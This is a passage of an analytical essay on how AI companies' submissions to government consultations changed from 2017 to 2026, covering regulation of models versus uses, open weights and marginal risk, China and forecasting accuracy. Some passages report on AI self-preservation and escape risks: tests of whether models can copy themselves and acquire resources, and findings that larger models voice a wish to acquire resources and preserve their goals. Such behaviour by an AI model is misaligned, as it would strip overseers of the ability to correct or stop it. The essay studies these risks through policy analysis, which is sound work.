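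Microsoft's statements show a change within one company, which the composition effect can't explain. In 2021 it wanted those closest to the people affected to be accountable, particularly for high-risk services. By 2023 it also wanted licences for developers. The two positions are compatible, because a text analysis service and a successor to GPT-4 could reasonably need different rules, but the 2021 summary made no exception for highly capable models.

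IBM's position hardly changed. In a policy paper, again not a consultation reply, IBM (2023) argued for directing oversight at specific applications, according to the potential harm from the end-use and the user. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, replying to the same NTIA consultation as OpenAI, supported risk-based rules that would fill gaps in existing law. In November 2023, as the EU negotiated the final text of its Act, several technology trade associations said in a joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), that the proposed rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models were inconsistent with a law meant to regulate uses according to risk, whatever the technology.

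Some developers of frontier models also resisted model-based rules in Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compiled a table of companies' lobbying. Much of it comes from press reports, so it is weaker evidence than signed submissions. According to the table, Google wanted duties to attach further down the chain of suppliers and customers, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. The table also records OpenAI arguing in 2023 that models like GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific uses, an argument it had made privately to EU officials in 2022. Strictly read, OpenAI's reply to NTIA is consistent with this position, because it reserved licences for future models, but on its own the reply gives a very different impression of the company.

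### Marginal risk and open weights

The dispute became more practical when NTIA asked about open model weights in 2024, because once weights are public, there may be no identifiable deployer to regulate, and the developer can no longer cut off someone who misuses the model. OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had recently disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

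Many respondents based their arguments on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already available. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Microsoft similarly argued that distributing a model widely may add no meaningful risk if the model is no more dangerous than information already on the internet.

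Suppose criminals use free scanning tools to make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small firms' computers, and 20 succeed. A laboratory then releases the weights of a model that finds software flaws. The criminals switch to it, and 30 of their 1,000 attempts a year succeed. The model's marginal risk is 10 break-ins a year, not 30, because the other 20 would have happened anyway.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. If a similar closed model is already on sale, and criminals evade its safeguards often enough to cause 28 break-ins a year, releasing the open model adds two. A company could then report a marginal risk of two break-ins a year, while a critic who compares the open model with scanning tools could report 10, and both would be correct.

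The number of people who try also matters. If the open model makes attacks so easy that attempts rise to 1,500, a 3% success rate produces 45 break-ins, 25 more than with scanning tools. A study that measured only how much the model helped each attacker would estimate the increase at 10.

Moving the baseline forward with every release can hide a large increase. If there are 20 break-ins to start with and each of ten successive models adds two, no single release looks serious, but the total doubles to 40. Comparing every model with one fixed year would reveal the increase. Hugging Face (2024) told NTIA that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. That supports the claim that withholding a particular set of weights achieves little in the long run, but it also means that the baseline keeps rising.

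OpenAI offered results from its own test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, from which it had concluded that the model posed no significant marginal risk. The researchers gave 50 biology experts and 50 students a set of tasks. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 25 experts in each group, the result is also compatible with a modest real benefit. Because the researchers recruited the participants, the study couldn't show whether such a model would lead more people to attempt an attack.

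OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks before releasing any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It would have exempted cheaper models because an assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget and evidence suggested that those models were much less dangerous. Officials can easily check a model's cost, but a fixed sum will buy more capability as training gets cheaper.

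OpenAI wrote in its reply that testers should retrain open-weight models in the ways an attacker might, because users who have the weights can add harmful abilities and often remove safeguards. It thought the difference between open and closed weights had little practical importance at the time, since it did not rate even its own most capable models as especially risky. It also expected the frontier capabilities current at the time to spread widely in the end. If so, holding back a model mostly delays that spread, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to powerful models so that they could strengthen their defences, and improving checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

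Microsoft combined both views in one document. For most risks, it recommended assessing the particular features of a release and, where wide distribution was the concern, releasing a model in phases. But it wrote that some capabilities, such as helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear threats, might be so serious that the right policy would be the same however widely the model was distributed. Such capabilities could trigger export restrictions and licensing of the model or the computers running it. GitHub (2024), a software-sharing platform that Microsoft owns, was more tentative. It wanted the consultation to gather evidence and help create a framework for deciding whether any policy was needed.

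NTIA largely accepted the case for waiting. According to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, NTIA's report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor their marginal risks. NTIA also noted that companies that publish weights, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, don't always do so for their most advanced models. The published weights may therefore provide little evidence about the ones these companies have kept.

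### Both views in one law

By the time the EU consulted on general-purpose AI in July 2024, its new Act had adopted both views. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, much as IBM and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked in 2021. But makers of general-purpose models also have duties, and they have more if their models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had suggested to NTIA.

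The consultation therefore took these duties as given and asked how model makers should meet them. Replying did not show that a company had come to accept model-based rules, since it would have to follow the resulting code of practice or find another way to comply regardless. The Commission's announcement did not attribute positions to individual companies.

The Act also partly addresses the deployer's complaint by requiring model makers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. A recruitment firm can use the documentation to choose a model and to meet some of its own duties. It still has to find out how the finished product treats its customers' applicants, which the model's maker can't know.

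In an undated policy paper on AI governance in America, Google also proposes dealing with the national security risks of frontier AI separately from the economic and social effects of widely deployed AI. A model that finds software flaws belongs to both categories once ordinary companies rely on it for their security, because a rule that delays its release leaves flaws in their software unrepaired for longer.

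## Which dangers the industry named

The dangers that companies described to governments changed along with the technology. Companies first wrote about bias, privacy and public distrust. Around 2023 the leading laboratories added weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote mostly about losing to China and about too much regulation. The older dangers still appeared, but more often in replies from other respondents, and some companies now attributed them to Chinese rivals or treated them as a problem of badly written law.

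### Bias, rights and distrust

Members of Parliament began with the problem of bias in 2017. The companies that answered them and the Lords often worried instead that people misunderstood AI and might reject it. Thales, a French aerospace company, raised the same worry with the European Commission in 2020. It complained that the Commission put the emphasis "more on concerns than on opportunities" and asked for examples of benefits that would help society accept AI.

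The Commission's 2020 questionnaire asked respondents to rate six concerns from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The concerns were that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation hard to obtain, or be inaccurate. The questionnaire had no separate item for weapons, cyberattacks or foreign competition, so the ratings don't measure how much companies worried about those.

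Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith analysed the ratings in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They started with 1,216 replies and removed 460 without an identifiable sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Each respondent's concern score is the plain average of its six ratings. A second score is the average of the respondent's ratings of six possible legal requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability. The researchers used regression to predict both scores for each type of respondent.

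| Type of respondent | Number in sample | Predicted concern about AI | Predicted support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were clearly less concerned than other respondents, but they still rated the dangers as important, with an average score of 3.92 out of 5. They also supported mandatory requirements, though less strongly. Other respondents' scores were so close to the maximum that the scale may understate the difference between the groups.

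The gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. Tallberg and colleagues measured the sector's strength with an index of 17 indicators, such as funding for start-ups. A business's predicted concern fell from about 4.1 with the weakest sector to 3.8 with the strongest, and its predicted support for strict rules fell from about 4.4 to 4.1. The researchers had expected the gap to widen because they reasoned that firms in strong sectors have more to gain from a permissive market, while campaigners there have already seen more of the harm.

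The national result is the weaker of the two. Belgium supplied 129 of the 505 replies because many organisations keep an office in Brussels. The sample counts the Japanese company Fujitsu as Belgian, for example, although the strength of Belgium's AI sector can't explain much about such a firm.

Respondents in countries with low concern also tended to want lighter rules. Tallberg and his co-authors take this to suggest that preferences about regulation partly depend on concern. The same pattern could also arise the other way around, because a company that wanted lighter rules had a reason to rate the dangers lower.

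### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Replies to NTIA's 2023 request on accountability included dangers that the Commission's questionnaire had not listed separately. Anthropic wanted tests of whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons or launch cyberattacks. It also proposed measuring persuasion by how far a model shifted the beliefs of a varied group of people. Since November 2022 it had been working with the Alignment Research Center on whether its model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without help.

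Some of these are dangers of misuse, in which a person uses the system to do harm. Self-copying is a danger of losing control, because the system would be acting against its makers' wishes and they might be unable to stop it. Asking for a test does not imply that a model would pass it, so Anthropic was describing what might go wrong with later systems as much as with its own.

OpenAI wrote that the risks from advanced models grow with their capabilities, particularly if a malicious actor directs a model or if the model is "not properly aligned with human values". Its existing automated tests mostly covered more familiar problems, such as erotic content, hateful content and self-harm, and it was still "exploring and building" tests for dangerous capabilities.

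Respondents still named the older dangers. Anthropic discussed a test for social bias covering nine characteristics, including race and religion, and noted that AI can be unfair in ways that other software is not. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote about trust and ethical deployment, and already gave maintaining American leadership as a reason for the rules it wanted. The dangers the industry named changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were new respondents.

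### OpenAI in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI's list of dangers also changed between its reply to NTIA in June 2023 and its reply to the White House in March 2025. Several sentences in the first reply have rough counterparts in the second.

The nearest match to its 2023 sentence about malicious actors and misaligned models is a request for tools and classified intelligence. Lehane wanted these to help companies reduce national security risks that frontier models make worse, "(e.g., cyber, CBRN)". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Misuse now appears as an example in brackets, and misaligned models are no longer mentioned. Lehane used the word "aligned" mostly for countries, and hoped that as much of the world as possible would be "aligned to democratic values".

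In 2023 OpenAI said it was essential to measure "advances in potentially dangerous capabilities", and described how it tested its own models. Lehane suggested that the government compare American AI with that of competitors and check foreign models for back doors. He also proposed federal test sites and technical standards for safeguarding frontier models, but companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

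OpenAI had also explained in 2023 how it taught its models to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily gave instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft. He also saw a privacy risk for DeepSeek's users, since Chinese law could require the company to hand over their data.

OpenAI's position changed most on regulation. In 2023 it had supported licences for the most capable future models. Lehane wrote that people's freedom to benefit from AGI needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

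A word count gives a rough measure of the change and allows a comparison with Google and Anthropic, which answered the same White House request. The rule is as follows:

- The count covers headings, body text and covering letters, but not footnotes, web addresses or PDF bookmarks.
- Every occurrence counts, so "Chinese Communist Party (CCP)" counts as two mentions of China.
- Catastrophic risk means "catastrophic", "existential", "dangerous capability" or "capabilities", "CBRN", and "biological weapon" with any ending.
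- Safety testing has two rows, one for "red team" with any ending and one for every word that begins with "evaluat".
- China means "China", "Chinese", "PRC" and "CCP".

| Terms | OpenAI, June 2023 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Google, March 2025 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Red team" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Evaluat-" | 13 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| China | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6 |

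OpenAI's second reply is more than twice as long as its first, so its references to testing fell even more steeply relative to length. Two of the six remaining "evaluat-" words refer to other countries' readiness for American chips and ways for agencies to buy software, not to testing AI.

The first row is sensitive to the choice of search terms. "Catastrophic" appears in none of the four documents, and all five hits for OpenAI in 2023 are for "dangerous capabilities". The China row is much less sensitive, because no reasonable choice of terms would bring its counts of 0 and 36 close together.

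### The danger of losing to China

Lehane began his argument about China with the Communist Party's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model shows that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He argued that American state laws and copyright claims restrict American companies more than Chinese ones, and that if Chinese AI spreads, the party gains data from the people who use it and influence over the countries that depend on it. He concluded that rules that slow American companies endanger national security.

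R1 is decent evidence that the lead was small, though Lehane rated its reasoning as no better than that of several American models. It is not evidence that regulation was the reason. The 781 state measures he counted were bills, not laws, and the governor vetoed the one he named, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. His point about enforcement is more convincing, because a state can sue a company in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou that gives its model away online.

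The boldest claim is Lehane's, that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data and American companies lose the protection of fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He gave no estimate of how much the disputed data improves a model. In the same reply, he asked the government to keep strict controls on sales of advanced chips to China. That request makes sense only if chips also matter a great deal, in which case copyright alone is unlikely to settle the race.

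Anthropic (2025) also wanted America to stay ahead of China, but it worried mainly that an adversary would misuse a powerful model or steal one. It wrote that a single theft could seriously harm the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips it was not allowed to buy. Anthropic therefore asked for secure channels between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies, and for new security standards for the computers that train and run AI.

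It also wanted tighter controls on chips, including restrictions on the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and a lower limit on how many advanced chips buyers in many countries could order without review. The limit was then 1,700 chips, or about $40 million. So the premise that China is a dangerous rival can support more government control as well as less.

Anthropic put biological weapons near the start of its reply, along with the worrying test results for its own model. It warned about DeepSeek's R1 but wrote that the model did not itself have capabilities that mattered directly to national security. It also raised an economic danger that the other two treated mainly as a question of training. It asked the government to collect better data on how AI affects work and to study how AI might affect the tax base.

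Anthropic's list of dangers was narrower in 2025 than in 2023. Its 2023 reply named deception and models that copy themselves, but its 2025 reply mentioned neither and addressed loss of control mainly by requesting a study of security for highly agentic models. Its view of competition had also changed. In 2023 it treated the race itself as a hazard, warning that careless disclosure rules could "accelerate race dynamics" between developers or hostile states. In 2025 it recommended export controls to widen the American lead.

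Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage about patents. Google's main concern was regulation. It wrote that policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and it listed privacy among three areas of law that can keep developers from the data they need. It also objected that export rules overburdened American cloud providers like itself. But it linked progress towards AGI to a need for new federal work on national security, though its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. It wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for CBRN and cybersecurity threats.

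OpenAI put the danger from China first, Google put misguided regulation first, and Anthropic put misuse and theft first. In their replies, none of the three laboratories used "aligned" or "alignment" to describe a model's values. Google used the words for friendly countries and international standards, and Anthropic used them for export controls.

### Sorting ten thousand replies

Three companies' replies are a small part of the 10,068 that the White House received. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 replies closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organisations, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and similar bodies.

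For the full set, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a long list of instructions. It had to identify the sender, place it in one of three groups and pick the two worldviews, out of six, that fitted the comment best:

- accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation;
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who favour open models and data;
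- safety advocates, who worry about long-term and catastrophic risks;
- supporters of public interest AI, who stress rights and inclusion;
- national security hawks, who see AI as a strategic asset.

The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After manual corrections, 9,583 remained: 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

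Carvão and colleagues found that nearly all the technology companies wanted American leadership but disagreed about how to get it. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were mostly accelerationist, while IBM and Microsoft said more about trust and documentation. Venture capital firms were the most opposed to regulation. Companies rarely advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception, and they rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination, which civil rights groups wrote about at length. Companies had raised bias in earlier consultations, so its near absence from their replies is a change, but the study covers only one year and can't show when the change happened.

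The sorting has two weaknesses. The paper reports no accuracy rate against human coders. In a trial, Gemini agreed with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on about 85% of worldviews, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Gemini was also instructed to label a comment as that of a national security hawk if it stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked about that, so a company could get the label by repeating the question.

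The grouping is also a problem, because the researchers instructed Gemini to classify all trade associations as civil society, including those that represent technology companies. And they discarded comments that offered no constructive policy advice, such as one that said AI "has no place in the future of America". That is reasonable for a study of policy, but it leaves some of the strongest objections out of a count of dangers.

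The close reading is more informative than the labels, though it contains at least one error. The paper quotes Anthropic as warning that a theft could "collapse the export control regime". Anthropic actually made the milder claim that a theft could "significantly harm" the regime.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, examined a different subset of roughly 755 comments, from organisations of all kinds. It found that some wanted faster innovation and others wanted more guardrails. Many asked for rules on high-risk uses, and even some that agreed with the administration's emphasis on speed accepted that guardrails were needed. Organisations also often asked for a national privacy law, and many raised the risk that training AI infringes copyright. The government's Action Plan of July 2025 did not take up rules on high-risk uses, a privacy law or the copyright concerns.

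This is compatible with the picture of an industry that favours minimal regulation, though it sounds more cautious. The IAPP counted companies together with universities, charities and local governments, and reported its results in words such as "many" and "numerous", without figures for each group. Its analysis is good evidence that concern about privacy and high-risk uses was still common among organisations in 2025, but not of how common it was among companies that make AI.

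### What an omission can show

A company that stops mentioning a danger may have decided the danger has shrunk, or it may be answering a different question. In 2023 NTIA asked how to show that AI systems were safe and trustworthy. The 2025 request, as NITRD describes it, sought actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies needlessly burdensome requirements. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) adds that officials had already made beating China a priority and were dismantling the previous administration's safety-focused policies.

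The wording of the question changes how much an omission reveals. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a company still takes a danger seriously or has stopped doing so. When the question is about safety, companies that still take it seriously leave it out 10% of the time, and those that have stopped leave it out 60% of the time. If a reply omits the danger, the chance that the company has stopped worrying is

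0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

When the question is about dominance, both kinds of company have less reason to bring the danger up. If the figures are 80% and 95%, the same omission gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

These percentages are invented, but they show why OpenAI's silence in 2025 is weak evidence about its beliefs. In February 2025, a few weeks before Lehane's letter, OpenAI wrote in the safety report for a research tool called deep research that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. That report was not a consultation reply, but it shows that OpenAI had not concluded that the danger was shrinking.

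OpenAI could also leave the subject to the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Forum (2025) replied to the same request one day after OpenAI and described its purpose as managing the most significant risks that frontier AI poses to national security and public safety.

OpenAI's replies between 2023 and 2025 also fit this explanation, because the company discussed dangers when the government asked about them. NIST, the federal standards agency, had asked about testing, and OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* has sections on dangerous capabilities and red teaming. In March 2024, when the government asked about the risks of open weights, OpenAI wrote about catastrophic risks.

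But the question doesn't fully explain OpenAI's choice of subjects, because Anthropic had the same invitation and still wrote at length about biological weapons. OpenAI could have done so too. Its choice mattered for an official who read only the replies, because OpenAI asked for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, and an official needs to know how dangerous those models may be to judge that request.

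In its sentence about disproportionate attention, Google claimed that policymakers had overrated the risks relative to the costs of regulation. That could be true even if the risks were growing. But unlike an omission, it is a claim about danger, so Google can be held accountable for it.

### The replies of October 2025

The White House's second request of the year made it even harder to raise dangers. OSTP (2025), the White House science office, asked which rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that the request ignored serious harms AI was already causing, and urged the office to withdraw it. Interest was also much lower than in March. The forum post *White House OSTP AI Deregulation Public Comment Period Ends* (2025) reported only 243 comments shortly before the deadline.

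Most industry respondents now saw regulation as the main danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) strongly supports the Action Plan. According to Axios, the Chamber and others wanted Congress or the administration to override state AI laws and speed up permits for data centres. The Chamber did name one security danger, that exports might give competitors sensitive technology. Lehane (2025) opened OpenAI's letter with America's current lead in AI.

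Hedger (2025), responding for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, gave its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and for free expression", which implies that the internet needs protection from governments. NetChoice wanted the White House to scrap the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made under the previous administration, and called their terms vague and subjective.

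NetChoice also raised bias in its reply, but as a drafting problem. Axios reports that the association found the question of what counts as bias "impossibly vague" and argued that civil rights, housing and disability laws already forbid discrimination by AI. They do, but someone has to notice the discrimination before the laws can be enforced, and a rejected applicant seldom sees how the software treated anyone else. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked for independent audits of systems used in housing, lending and employment, which would look for discrimination without waiting for a complaint.

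## Did the claims follow the evidence?

The most charitable explanation of the changes since 2017 is that companies described AI differently because AI had become different. It depends on three premises:

1. Companies changed their claims after capabilities changed.
2. The claims moved in the direction that the evidence pointed.
3. Companies changed their claims even when this was costly to them.

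The premise about cost matters because the other two could be true of a company that followed the evidence only when it was convenient.

### How long the replies took

The timing broadly supports the view that the claims followed the evidence. In 2017 companies mostly told Parliament about narrow systems, which were what they had at the time. In 2023, after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to NTIA about general models with dangerous abilities. The table pairs each of four releases with an early consultation reply that discusses what the release showed.

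| Release | What it showed | Early reply on the subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 11 June 2020 | One model can do many language tasks | IBM, on general-purpose tools and pre-trained models, by 6 August 2021 | Up to 421 days |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Millions of people will use such a model directly | OpenAI, 12 June 2023 | 194 days |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | A general model can pass professional exams, and can also give dangerous advice | OpenAI, 12 June 2023 | 90 days |
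| Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, 23 January 2025 | A model can carry out tasks on websites for its user | Anthropic, on highly agentic models, 6 March 2025 | 42 days |

Each lag is a maximum, since another company may have raised the subject earlier in a smaller consultation. The match for GPT-3 is also loose, because IBM's example in 2021 was Watson Studio, and the company could have made the same argument if GPT-3 had never existed.

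The lag between a product's release and a company's submission about it depends partly on when consultations open, so its fall from about fourteen months to six weeks doesn't necessarily mean that companies got quicker at telling governments about their products. NTIA published its accountability request on 13 April 2023, when ChatGPT was 134 days old and GPT-4 was 30 days old. OpenAI replied 60 days later, which made the lag 194 days for ChatGPT and 90 days for GPT-4, and the difference comes entirely from their release dates. NTIA had also named ChatGPT in one of its questions, which Anthropic reproduced in its reply, so a company that mentioned the product wasn't necessarily volunteering information. In Britain, the Lords inquiry on large language models, to which OpenAI (2024) submitted written evidence, didn't call for views until July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release.

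Some claims about AI agents came before the capability, so they don't fit the premise as worded. In June 2023, nineteen months before OpenAI released Operator, Anthropic proposed testing whether models could upload themselves to the internet and earn money. Anthropic could still have been following evidence, such as a trend or a laboratory result. But if a claim counts as following the evidence whether it comes before or after the product, timing can hardly count against the explanation.

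### What the companies had already published

Companies may also have known more than they wrote. Outsiders can't see unpublished results, but a company knew at least what its research papers reported. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, seventeen days before the consultation on the European Commission's White Paper closed. In one experiment, people who tried to tell the model's short news articles from human-written ones were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result had been public for more than a year when the EU received replies on its draft AI Act.

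OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is more specific about danger than the reply the company sent to NTIA that June. The card's abstract lists convincing but subtly false text, greater skill at giving illicit advice, and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. In its reply, OpenAI cited the card but did not repeat these findings, and its warning about public safety concerned future models. It also left out the card's report that, in preliminary tests, the Alignment Research Center had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. Since OpenAI omitted both reassuring and worrying findings, a wish to keep the reply short explains the omissions at least as well as a wish to hide risks.

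Anthropic's reply had a more awkward gap. It described research in which a language model wrote true-or-false statements to test models for worrying traits, such as a desire for power. Anthropic reported 90–100% agreement between people and the model that the statements tested what they were supposed to test, but left out the test results. The linked paper, from December 2022, reported that larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. This finding bears directly on whether people can control such models, but an official had to follow the link to learn it.

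### Whose forecasts were right

The case that claims moved in the same direction as the evidence is strongest for general capability, where both companies' claims and what AI could do grew between 2017 and 2025. It is harder to judge whether the claims grew by the right amount.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He took predictions with dates, most of them numerical, and checked what had happened by October 2026. He compared predictions from AI experts, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events. He also included his own, some of which he had made for LEAP, a forecasting panel.

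Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests it would have been sensible to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. He attributes some of his error to misreading a logarithmic trend. On such a trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two percentage points next time will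 make a forecast that is much too low.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the researchers predicted about 29 years for something that took 21 months, roughly 17 times the actual time. A company leader who predicted six months for something that took 18 underestimated the time by a factor of three.

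This is good evidence that company leaders weren't simply exaggerating, but it has limits. Todd scored what leaders said in public, not what their companies submitted to consultations. He also covered a period of fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will do well. Such people do worse at other times. For example, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 as a miss.

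Company leaders do much worse on the same website because it scores forecasts by their deadlines. By September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and judged only one correct. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts are far too few for a meaningful success rate. Under a strict deadline, a forecast that comes true two months late also counts the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd considered how late it was. Todd's method is probably more useful to an official deciding when a law needs to be ready.

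The claims about danger followed the evidence less closely. OpenAI gave misuse less attention in its letter to the White House than in its 2023 reply, although it had reported growing biological risks only weeks before the letter. Of the three laboratories, only Anthropic presented such evidence prominently. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came too late to affect any of these replies.

Even a perfect forecasting record would not show that a company was sincere. Anthropic told the White House that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new capacity for AI. A company that wanted more power stations would have made a high forecast whether or not it believed it. If the forecast turns out to be right, that will show Anthropic understood its industry's needs, but not why it raised them. The researchers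 who answered "2054", by contrast, had little obvious reason to mislead anyone, and they seem to have been wrong by decades. Inaccurate forecasts made in good faith are common, especially about a technology that has just sped up.

### Statements against interest

Several consultation replies contain statements that harm the company that made them. Courts sometimes give extra weight to such statements, on the theory that people rarely make them unless they believe them.

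In 2023 OpenAI supported licences for future models and suggested that the enormous computing power it used was a good basis for additional duties on "actors like us". Anthropic went further. It proposed red teaming, registration and a requirement that companies disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, though not necessarily to the public. It suggested that carefully designed liability rules could penalise companies that failed to look for risks and report them. It also raised the possibility of remote or on-site monitoring, with enforcement against developers who broke the rules.

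Anthropic also corrected a mistake that could have helped it reassure officials. It wrote that many people outside the laboratories thought AI evaluation was more mature than it was, and wrongly assumed that precise tests existed for whatever policymakers cared about.

One objection is that the companies gave up little at the time by making these offers. OpenAI wanted licences only for future models, and Anthropic's suggested threshold for registering training runs was about five times the computing power that outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Neither proposal would have restricted the companies' existing products. Anthropic also opposed making developers liable for every harm, because they can't foresee or control all the uses of a general model.

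The duties a company accepts may also cost it less than the ones it avoids. Imbue found that 20 corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based" in their replies to NTIA, and that it was the only one of them to oppose the approach. It argued that risk-based rules rely on impact assessments and internal procedures at the expense of people's right to sue. It considered making companies responsible for what their products do a much stronger restraint than an audit. Imbue was arguing against its own interest, since the rule would bind it too, though a company with fewer customers has less to lose from lawsuits.

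The most serious objection is that regulation can help large companies by hurting their smaller rivals more. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, summarise the economist George Stigler's theory that regulation often serves the firms it regulates. Each large firm has a lot at stake, so it has a strong reason to influence the rules, while the public's interest is spread over millions of people. This needn't involve corruption, because officials may depend on the industry's expertise. The second Lords inquiry warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, as quoted in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

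Suppose, using invented figures, that a compulsory audit costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. If the audit drives the start-up out of business and its customers move to the large company, the large company may gain more than the $2 million it spent. Supporting the audit would then be in the large company's interest, even though the audit places a real duty on it.

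OpenAI anticipated this criticism and asked that new rules preserve everyone's ability "to fairly compete and innovate". A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, such as a start-up that sells recruitment software, but under a licensing system a new laboratory would still need a regulator's permission to train a frontier model. Anthropic asked for guidance on how laboratories could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. Such cooperation could improve testing, but it would also bring the leading firms closer together.

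The argument about incumbents works less well against admissions of ignorance. Telling NTIA that testers can miss dangerous behaviour doesn't raise a competitor's costs, although it did support the public funding that Anthropic wanted for research in its own specialities. Anthropic's 2025 statement that its newest model had become better at supporting biological weapons development is the hardest to dismiss, because it gave officials a reason to restrict a product already on sale, in reply to a request about American dominance. The admission may also have advertised Anthropic's power and candour, but an official could compare it with published test results. The premise that companies made claims at a cost to themselves therefore holds for a few statements, most of them from one company, and not for the industry.

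### What the replies cited

A company that followed the evidence could be expected to cite some of it. The table therefore classifies the support given for 13 claims, taken from consultation replies of 2017, 2021, 2023 and 2025, as a measurement, an example, an authority or nothing. "Measurement" includes references to documents in which the company reports its own tests. The claims are prominent ones rather than a random sample, so the totals do not show rates for the industry as a whole.

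| Year | Company or association | Claim | Support given with it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google | New uses for algorithms will continue to appear | Cheaper computing as a reason, without figures | Nothing |
| 2017 | Google | People can trust systems they can't see inside | Microwaves and cars | Example |
| 2021 | Google | Publishing ranking signals helps manipulators | Its own evidence from 2017 | Authority |
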